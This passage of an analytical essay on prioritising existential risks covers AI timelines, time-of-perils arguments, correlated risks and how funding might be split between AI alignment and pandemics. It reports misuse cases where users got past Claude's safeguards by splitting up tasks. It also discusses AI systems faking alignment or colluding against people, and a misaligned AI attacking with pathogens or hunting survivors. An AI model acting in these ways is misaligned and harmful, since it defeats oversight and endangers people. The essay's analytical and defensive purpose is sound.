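| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 | 0.1% |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 | 0.4% |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 1.2% |
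| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 | 2.4% |

Even the latest of these dates leaves the other risks only a small chance of striking first.

Ord thinks a single date for the arrival of transformative AI is misleading. He gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now, and Kokotajlo's equivalent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord wants people to plan for the whole range, with some extra weight on early dates because the world is least prepared for those.

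Slow projects are more attractive than they look to someone who plans around one early date for transformative AI. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same calculation applies to a new institution for preventing pandemics or war. But Ord also expects AI safety to become less neglected, which makes direct work on it more valuable now than later. In 2014 he emphasised reasons to postpone such work.

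Later forecasts point to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's group predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter again. Halstead gave a 60% chance of this milestone by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All three assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Automating software engineering would speed up the research that leads to superintelligence, though it isn't the same as building it. By November, some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

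The forecasters with the latest dates also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to expect the true date to be earlier than superforecasters predict, though an error over 18 months doesn't show how wrong a forecast for 2050 is.

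### Testing the riskiest part first

People who run ordinary projects have a good reason to start with the part most likely to fail, which is that they can give up cheaply if it does. The town with the vaccination clinic should find out whether it can get a licence before it puts up a building. Suppose the application costs £5,000 and has a 60% chance of failing, while the building costs £500,000 and has a 5% chance of failing. If the town applies first, it expects to spend

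£5,000 + 0.4 × £500,000 = £205,000.

If it builds first, it expects to spend

£500,000 + 0.95 × £5,000 = £504,750.

A general rule follows. Suppose tests A and B cost c_A and c_B and have probabilities p_A and p_B of showing that the project can't work. Doing A first costs c_A + (1 − p_A) × c_B on average, because the team pays for B only if A succeeds. Doing B first costs c_B + (1 − p_B) × c_A. The first total is smaller when

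c_A / p_A < c_B / p_B.

The team should therefore begin with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of failure, which is not always the test most likely to fail. A £1,000 soil survey with a 10% chance of ruling out a site should come before a £100,000 planning inquiry with a 50% chance, because the ratios are £10,000 and £200,000.

The town saves money only because it can stop partway. If it had to pay for both the licence and the building whatever happened, it would spend £505,000 in either order. Humanity can't abandon the attempt to survive and keep the resources it would have used, so the rule gives no direct reason to start with alignment.

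Developers can abandon a particular AI system, though. If the project is to build superintelligence and alignment is the part most likely to fail, a company should find out whether it can align the system before paying for the rest. OpenAI did something like this on a small scale when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison fails if rivals carry on, or if the only conclusive way to test a superintelligence is to build one.

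Researchers can also abandon an approach, as MIRI did when it dropped its engineering-heavy alignment programme and later put its effort into campaigning for a halt. If it had found out sooner that the programme would fail, it could have started campaigning sooner. Cheap tests of whether an alignment method can work are therefore worth funding early, even for a funder who plans to spend most of the money on pandemics first. If the results were bad, the funder would learn that preventing pandemics will do less for the long-run future than expected, unless somebody can delay superintelligence.

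### Whether later dangers make today's work less valuable

Removing a risk now does little for the long-run future if another one soon ends civilisation. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad extends this point to every later century and argues that people who think existential risk is very high should place less value on reducing it.

His basic model gives each century the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect about four more centuries' worth of value, compared with nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

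Suppose somebody halves the risk for this century only. If the risk is 20% per century, this raises the chance of surviving the century by ten percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries of value, counting this one, so the gain is half a century of value. If the risk is 2% per century, the chance rises by only one point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. In this model, halving a larger risk raises the chance of survival more, but survival is worth proportionally less, so the gain doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century of value.

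Reducing existential risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less if the pessimists are right that the risk is high. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% a century as when it is 20%.

The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall permanently if humanity survives it. Thorstad accepts that this could make reducing existential risk extremely valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives his figures for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, in this century alone.

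| Length of the dangerous period | Gain if later risk is 1% a century | Gain if it is 0.1% | Gain if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through Saturday. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die even if they survive Saturday, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

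Thorstad doubts several reasons for expecting the risk to fall. People might become wiser and cooperate more, but even uniting all countries would increase governments' concern for global risks at most about twentyfold, which he thinks isn't nearly enough. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too. In a 2022 version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he called the hypothesis "probably false" (Thorstad 2022). In the journal version, he finds the arguments for it inconclusive.

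Readers raised other objections in the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One found it implausible that risk would stay high, because an infection, for example, usually either kills someone or passes. Another replied that the first reader was looking only at survivors, and that technology could keep producing new dangers.

*High risk, low reward* leaves out the most important argument for a permanent fall in risk, which is that aligned AI could bring it about. Thorstad says in a footnote that the argument is too large for the paper. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to a related paper of his, relies on that argument. The reply suggests that a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance of surviving long enough to reach it, would make preventing extinction only about 100 times less valuable. That value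 would still be enormous if the future could contain enough people.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million a century after this one. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% then adds about 200 centuries to humanity's expected survival, and nearly all of that gain comes from the 1% case. This will not persuade anyone unwilling to let such a small chance decide everything.

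The reply also assumes a lot about AI. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists 18 premises that a strong version of it may need. Five of them concern what happens once developers have built an aligned AI:

- It can deal with the other existential risks.
- It can stop any misaligned AI that somebody builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad aims ever controls it.
- No unknown danger catches everyone by surprise.

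If these five premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be 24%. Bernard points out that several are probably linked, since an AI that can prevent pandemics and wars is also more likely to be able to stop a rival. The same calculation for all 18 premises gives 0.56%, although Bernard warns against taking this figure seriously because some premises may be unnecessary.

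Even with only a 24% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth about 38 centuries. But as a commenter on *Contra Thorstad* noted, this reply doesn't help people who don't expect superintelligence. They would need another reason to think the risk will fall.

Thorstad's argument gives no reason to prioritise either pandemics or alignment just because one comes sooner. If both threaten this century, high risk in later centuries reduces the value of preventing either one by the same factor. The reply does give a reason to prioritise alignment, because it holds that aligned AI would end the dangerous period. If that AI is also only a few years away, the other risks have little time to cause a catastrophe before it arrives.

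People who doubt that AI will end the dangerous period have more reason to work early on lasting institutions. In Thorstad's basic model, with a 20% risk per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in this century alone is worth a tenth of a century, while making the same cut in every century is worth more than five times as much.

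## Whether progress on one risk changes the others

Multiplying the probabilities of surviving each risk gives the probability of surviving all of them only if the risks are independent, and AI and pandemics probably aren't. Careless governments are more likely to manage both badly, and an AI model that helps alignment researchers might also help somebody make a pathogen.

Suppose developers have a 50% chance of solving alignment, and civilisation has a 90% chance of avoiding a pandemic that would end it. If these are independent, the chance of both is 45%. But suppose good government helps with both, so that the chance of avoiding the pandemic is 98% if developers solve alignment and 82% if they don't. The overall chance of avoiding the pandemic is still 90%, but the chance of both good outcomes is now

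0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49.

The chance of a good outcome is therefore a little higher than the simple product, but work on pandemics improves it much less. Eliminating the pandemic risk would add one percentage point instead of five, because nine in ten of these pandemics would happen in a world where alignment fails anyway.

### When one project affects two risks

Work on one risk can also change another directly. The table shows a project that raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 52%, with three possible side effects on pandemics.

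| Project | Developers solve alignment | No pandemic ends civilisation, if they do | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| No side effect | 52% | 90% | 46.8% |
| Also lowers pandemic risk | 52% | 92% | 47.8% |
| Also raises pandemic risk | 52% | 88% | 45.8% |

The project might lower pandemic risk by teaching models to recognise and refuse dangerous requests about biology. It might instead raise the risk by making models reliable enough that a company releases a powerful biology model it would otherwise have held back. The project does more than three times as much good in the first case as in the second. If the chance of avoiding a pandemic fell below about 86.5%, the project would do more harm than good.

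### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

If preventing catastrophes is expensive, preventing one changes the value of preventing another, even when their causes are unrelated, because each large project changes how rich society is. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that society may do better not to prevent a catastrophe even when preventing it looks worth the cost on its own.

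In one example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption as a share of today's, so a loss reduces welfare more when people are already poor.

| What society prevents | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
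|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption. If both are coming, people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one, so either project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But once society has prevented one, the future is no longer so poor, and people would give up only 33% to prevent the other, which is less than it costs.

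In this model, a second danger makes preventing the first more worthwhile, the opposite of the product argument's result. The results differ because people in the model survive the second catastrophe but are poorer, so they value what they have left more.

Martin and Pindyck also show that starting with the worst catastrophe can be a mistake. Suppose preventing the worst of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption, and people would give up half to do it. Preventing either of the others costs a fifth, and people would give up three-eighths. Preventing only the worst is as good as a permanent 33% rise in consumption. Preventing one of the others as well raises this to 39%, but preventing all three lowers it to 37%. The best choice is to prevent only the two smaller catastrophes, which is worth 41%. A government that began with the worst and then added whichever helped most would miss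 this combination.

Such projects cost far more than alignment research or pandemic prevention does now. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary cost-benefit test works for a few small projects. A long worldwide halt to AI might cost enough for their warning to apply, and a society that paid for one should require larger benefits relative to cost from its other expensive projects. Many cheap projects can together create the same problem. If each costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, society should stop after about 17, at the level of risk aversion used in the examples above.

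Martin and Pindyck applied the method to rough, partly speculative estimates for seven catastrophes, which didn't include AI. At the same level of risk aversion, society should prevent five of them, including bioterrorism, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With greater risk aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

If one policy would prevent two catastrophes, they can model the two as one, with a single cost. Their example is a policy against both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. Some policies may similarly address both AI and pandemics.

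### People who use AI to do harm

An AI that does whatever its user intends will help a user who intends to start a pandemic. An AI aligned with its developer can refuse, but only if it recognises what the user is doing and nobody has removed its safeguards. Part of the pandemic risk is therefore also AI risk, and a forecaster who lists the two separately must not count that part twice.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio then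 found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

An AI model that answers test questions well doesn't necessarily help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without some of their usual safety filters. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

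The AI group did get further through most of the steps. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The result surprised forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 27% of the AI group would succeed. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

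AI helps beginners much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that nearly 90% of those with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

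An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from an existential catastrophe. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. That would be a good reason for governments to act, but a funder can't tell from it how much AI adds to the risk of extinction.

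Ordinary biosecurity is some of the best protection against AI misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered their estimate to 0.4% if companies also made their models' safeguards harder to bypass and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. Screening would work even if an AI had willingly helped the customer.

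Evidence from actual misuse is clearest for hacking and conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Russian spies used its model Claude to run a system that automatically rewrote their malware whenever security products detected it. Criminals stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one, apparently without success.

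Many of these users got past the safeguards by hiding what the work was for or splitting it into small pieces. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the user split up the work. Better alignment with the developer's wishes helps only a little if the AI can't tell that a request is harmful.

The evidence is thinner for biology. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described five cases of research that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic chose all its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is. They also don't show what the same people would have managed without AI.

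### How a misaligned AI might attack

A misaligned AI trying to kill people might use a pathogen, start a war or shut down power and water supplies. Defences against these dangers could therefore reduce the risk from AI even if alignment failed.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons into steps: a model can help, someone releases the agent, and many people die. Chin treats this as misuse by people, but an AI could also release a pathogen. Refusing dangerous requests works only at the start of the chain, and only against human misuse. Vaccines and air filters work after a pathogen is released, whether by a person or an AI.

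Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI tries to kill everyone, and that in half of those cases it would use a pathogen. If better defences stopped half of those attacks, they would reduce the risk from AI by 2.5 percentage points. But an AI that failed with a pathogen might try something else. If it then succeeded four times in five, the defences would reduce the risk by only 0.5 percentage points.

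Reducing the risk from AI by half a percentage point is still worthwhile. If engineered pandemics started by people carry a 3% risk and the same defences halve it, they remove 1.5 points of that risk, and the extra half point from AI increases their value by a third. These numbers are invented, and there is much less evidence for this link than for human misuse. People are already trying to misuse AI, but no AI is known to have tried to start a pandemic.

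### What a war would do to AI development

War could help alignment by destroying chip factories and slowing AI, or hurt it by making governments race. Suppose developers have a 60% chance of solving alignment in peacetime, 65% after a war that slows AI, and 45% after a war that intensifies the race. If both kinds of war are equally likely, the average chance after a war is 55%, so making war ten percentage points less likely raises the overall chance of solving alignment by half a percentage point. If a war is three times as likely to slow AI as to intensify the race, the average is 60%, and preventing war doesn't change the chance of solving alignment, though it still saves lives and protects civilisation.

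Nobody has good evidence about whether a war between the leading AI powers would make companies build superintelligence faster, because those powers have not fought each other. Anthropic's report shows that a war can draw AI developers into weapons work. A small Russian team used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones, and trained its targeting system on footage of fighting in Ukraine. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. But the team members were probably freelancers using an existing commercial model, so the case doesn't show that war would speed up companies' work on superintelligence.

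### Whether alignment methods fail together

Developers can combine several alignment methods in the hope that one works when another fails, a strategy engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works only if the methods fail for different reasons.

They imagine ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

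0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the methods add nothing.

To find out which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai took seven alignment methods and considered whether each might fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the cost of the method, such as a less capable AI.
- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
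- The AI starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.
- Several AI systems work together against people.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the AI misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- What the AI learns in alignment training carries over badly to new situations.

| Method | How it is supposed to work | Conditions under which it might fail |
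|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training rewards the answers that people rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue, and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the AI's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
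| Scientist AI | The AI explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

The methods that are easiest to add to current models tend to fail under the same conditions. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation could all fail if an AI pretended to be aligned, if its capabilities increased suddenly, or if people couldn't judge its answers. Six of the seven methods could fail if alignment training carried over badly to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, which would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies have little reason to build it.

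Debate and representation engineering look like a good pair, because bad generalisation is the only problem that could make both fail. Dung and Mai want more research on combining them, but nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai's study is theoretical, and they call it exploratory and uncertain. In their summary, for example, they treat iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety tests, which might catch failures that training misses. Two methods with the same weakness also won't always fail together, because a jump in capabilities might be large enough to make human feedback fail but too small to make debate fail.

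Even a small chance of a shared failure limits what extra methods can achieve. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI learns to deceive people early enough to defeat every method in use, and that otherwise each method has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that every method fails is 14.5% with one method, 5.95% with two and about 5.1% with three. Adding more methods can never bring that chance below 5%.

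A less reliable method can then be more valuable. If a new method worked only half the time but was unaffected by deception, it would cut that remaining 5% to 2.5%. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour methods that fail for different reasons over methods that fail less often. How addressable alignment is for a funder therefore depends on which method the money supports. A fourth method with the usual weaknesses might reduce the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

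Alignment methods could all fail together, which is also a reason not to rely on alignment alone. A vaccine still works if an AI has lied about its goals, and so does a manual power station switch that the AI can't reach. Such defences might prevent only some disasters, but they could help when every alignment method has failed.

They may lose that advantage if people build and run them with the same AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if similar models write, defend and test a piece of software, all of them may miss the same flaw. In an experiment it describes, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents running on 23 models write 48 versions of one program, and many of the versions failed in the same ways. The paper also cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. These results concern ordinary software mistakes, not AI systems with bad goals,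 but they give hospitals and power companies a reason to keep some safeguards that people can check and operate without AI.

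## Whether to concentrate effort or divide it

Those who put alignment first and those who put its preconditions first both choose one place to start. Others would divide the effort among all the large risks because they expect diminishing returns, with the first work on each risk doing the most good. The first million dollars spent on a risk can pay for obvious precautions that nobody has taken, while the thousandth million pays for whatever is left.

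### How diminishing returns change the answer

Suppose AI carries a 40% risk of existential catastrophe and pandemics carry a 10% risk, and each $100 million spent on either one halves its remaining risk. The first $100 million spent on AI removes 20 percentage points of risk, the second removes 10, and the third 5. A graph of total risk removed against spending would be concave, meaning it rises steeply and then flattens out.

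If nobody spends anything, humanity has a 54% chance of surviving both risks. The table shows four ways of spending $400 million.

| Money for AI | Money for pandemics | AI risk left | Pandemic risk left | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400 million | 40% | 0.6% | 59.6% |
| $200 million | $200 million | 10% | 2.5% | 87.8% |
| $300 million | $100 million | 5% | 5% | 90.3% |
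| $400 million | $0 | 2.5% | 10% | 87.8% |

The first $200 million should go to AI. Both risks then stand at 10%, so the next $100 million would do equally well spent on either, and from there the funder should keep the two risks equal. But spending everything on AI does no better in this example than an even split. The funder can still use Elga and colleagues' rule, which compares survival probability with addressability, to decide where the next dollar should go. Each risk's addressability now falls as money is spent on it, however.

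If AI risk were harder to reduce, the best split wouldn't necessarily move much money away from it. If halving AI risk cost $400 million instead of $100 million, the best split would still give AI about $340 million of the $400 million budget. The chance of surviving both risks would then be 72.7%, compared with 72% if AI got the whole budget.

This argument is about total spending, so it doesn't require each donor to give to several causes. If nobody had spent anything on AI or pandemics, a donor with $1 million should give it all to AI. If others had already spent $300 million on AI and nothing on pandemics, that donor should give it all to pandemics. Researchers can likewise spend their whole careers on one risk, as long as somebody is working on the others.

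Returns don't always diminish from the start, though. If a vaccine factory costs $80 million, a funder who splits that amount between two such factories protects nobody, because neither can be finished. Soares's argument about sequential research gives a different exception. If part of alignment research takes 25 years however many people work on it, extra money for that part is wasted long before the problem is solved.

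### Splitting evenly when the estimates are poor

One early online essay on the mathematics of existential risk argued that people who start with the same estimate for every risk, and see little evidence to change it, should divide a large sum about equally among the risks. The argument relied on diminishing returns. It assumed that funders pay for the most efficient projects first, so later projects achieve less. Returns must also shrink eventually because no risk can fall below zero.

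Suppose the funder in the example above knows that one risk is 40% and the other 10%, but not which is which. Putting all $400 million on one of them gives an 87.8% chance of survival if the guess is right and 59.6% if it is wrong, an average of 73.7%. Splitting the money evenly gives 87.8% either way. Finding out which risk is larger would let the funder choose the best split and reach 90.3%, about 2.5 percentage points more than the even split.

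With a small sum, the choice hardly matters, because the first million dollars does about the same good on average whether the funder splits it between the two approaches or guesses which is better and funds only that one.

The essay didn't recommend an even split when people can tell the risks apart. It pointed out that halving a 20% risk is more realistic than eliminating a 10% one, which favours working on the larger risk. It also mentioned the argument that an aligned superintelligence could deal with the other dangers.

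Ord, the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament all ranked AI above nuclear war and pandemics as a cause of extinction or existential catastrophe, so we aren't completely ignorant about how these risks compare. The optimiser's curse is a reason to trust that ranking less, and so to move somewhat, but not all the way, towards an even split.

### Three layers of defence

Money can also be divided among different defences against the same risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to recover from a global catastrophe. A risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is

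p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response then fails, and e is the chance that resilience fails after that. Halving any of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one people can halve the most times with the money they have.

Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 50% chance of starting, a 40% chance of then becoming a global catastrophe, and a 10% chance of then killing everyone. The probability of extinction is therefore 2%. Cutting the first figure by five percentage points lowers the probability of extinction to 1.8%, while cutting the last by the same amount lowers it to 1%.

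The advice to work on the weakest part applies when several requirements must all hold, because an extra percentage point does the most good on the requirement least likely to hold. The advice reverses when a catastrophe has to get through several layers of protection, since an extra point then does the most good on the strongest layer. But points are usually much harder to gain there. If the strongest layer has a 10% chance of failing, a five-point gain means halving that chance, so it is fairer to compare halvings of each layer's chance of failure than to compare percentage points.

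The two structures also differ in what complete success in one area achieves. A perfect vaccine against every pathogen would end the danger from pandemics even if prevention were very poor. Solving alignment completely would still leave humanity exposed to nuclear war, unless the aligned AI could prevent it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the example of a large asteroid to show when a layer of defence isn't worth funding. Once the asteroid has hit the Earth, hardly anything could stop the damage from becoming global, so the probability that it does (g) is close to 100%, and nobody knows how to halve it. Money would do more good spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food for the survivors.

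Concentrating effort may also make sense for superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals, and point out that a deliberate attacker can anticipate survival plans. Such an AI could search for hidden shelters, which a virus can't do. If response and resilience would almost certainly fail against it, the money should go to prevention, which includes alignment. Against a weaker AI, people might still be able to shut it down or restore power and water, so prevention, response and resilience would all be worth funding.

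Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that funding all three layers is best when each has a decent chance of stopping the risk, but only if the total budget is fairly large. A small budget may run out while the best layer is still the best place to spend it. They don't work out how to divide money among different risks, though they say their model could be extended to cover this. They also leave out interactions between layers, such as travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment.

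If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each, which is 1 − (c × g × e). Suppose the three probabilities for AI are 30%, 80% and 90%, which makes its risk of extinction 21.6%. Halving any of them would raise the chance of surviving both AI and the 2% pandemic by 10.6 percentage points. Halving any of the pandemic's three would raise it by 0.8 points. AI should therefore come first unless halving one of its probabilities takes more than about 13 times as much effort as halving one of the pandemic's.

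### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Few people have figures like these, so many donors use a simpler method, the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework. It comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. In its mathematical form, the framework multiplies three quantities:

- Importance is the good done by solving one more per cent of the problem.
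- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve by increasing the resources for it by 1%.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources.

The good done by one more dollar is the product of the size of the risk, the share of it that a 1% increase in funding would remove, and the percentage by which the dollar increases funding. Suppose AI carries a risk of 10 percentage points and gets $500 million, while pandemics carry a risk of 3 points and get $1 billion. In both fields, a 1% increase in funding would remove 0.1% of the risk. Another $10 million increases AI funding by 2% and removes 0.02 points of risk. The same money increases pandemic funding by 1% and removes 0.003 points, so it does nearly seven times as much good when spent on AI.

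The framework requires a figure for each problem's tractability, which is usually the hardest input to estimate. People who can't estimate it often assume it is the same for every problem, so their ranking depends only on how large each problem is and how little money it gets.

Neglectedness can also mislead. It is a good guide if each doubling of a field's funding achieves about the same amount, because the next dollar then achieves half as much in a field with twice the money. It is a bad guide if a field has to reach a certain size before it achieves anything, or if nobody works on a problem because nobody can solve it.

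Another weakness is that the framework rates whole problems, although donors fund particular projects. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, objects that projects within one cause differ enormously in cost-effectiveness and in their chance of doing harm. An excellent project can miss out on funding because the average project in its field is poor. This problem also affects alignment, because the label covers very different kinds of work.

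### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) skips the three scores and directly compares AI safety research with preparing foods that need little sunlight. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block the sun for five to ten years. By one estimate, about 90% of the war's survivors would then starve, because the world stores only about half a year's food. Mushrooms, seaweed, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas might keep them alive if governments knew in advance how to produce enough.

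Denkenberger and colleagues built two versions of their model. One used a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other used estimates by co-author Anders Sandberg. They gave each input a range rather than a single number and drew 32,000 sets of values from those ranges. The table shows the average inputs for nuclear war and food.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
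|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-run potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Time the preparation stays useful | 20 years | About 75 years |

Both versions also included smaller disasters that cut food production by about 10%. In the survey version, preparing for these did about as much long-run good as preparing for nuclear war, but in Sandberg's version it did about a hundredth as much.

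The AI half of the model was the same in both versions, and its inputs imply an average existential risk from AI of about 5%. Its assumptions were that around 500 people would be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes. An extra researcher would cost about $6 million over a career and would eventually bring more people into the field.

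For both causes, the researchers assumed that each doubling of the total work achieves the same amount. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then do as much good as going from $50 million to $100 million.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey version: value compared with AI safety | Chance that food is better | Sandberg's version: value compared with AI safety | Chance that food is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
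| The next dollar | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

The fall from 400 to 6 shows how much diminishing returns can matter. People had spent less than $1 million directly on resilient foods, whereas the model valued AI safety research as if the field had already received $3 billion. The result is therefore compatible with AI being the larger danger. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues call AI safety more important in a companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, and say it should get more money in total.

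It isn't always clear how much money a field has already received. Companies have spent perhaps tens of millions of dollars developing mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria for commercial reasons. If $20 million of that counts as preparation, and another $100 million would still achieve the same total benefit, the advantage of the next dollar in the survey version falls from 400 times to about 50 times. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that the best first steps, such as planning how to tell leaders about these foods after a catastrophe, are cheap and haven't been taken.

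### How well the comparison holds up

Denkenberger and colleagues tested their result by setting the inputs for food to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. AI safety beat the next dollar spent on resilient foods only once they had set three inputs this way at the same time in the survey version of the model, and five in Sandberg's. They therefore call the case for funding resilient foods robust within the model, but say they are much less confident overall because nobody can predict civilisation's long-run future well.

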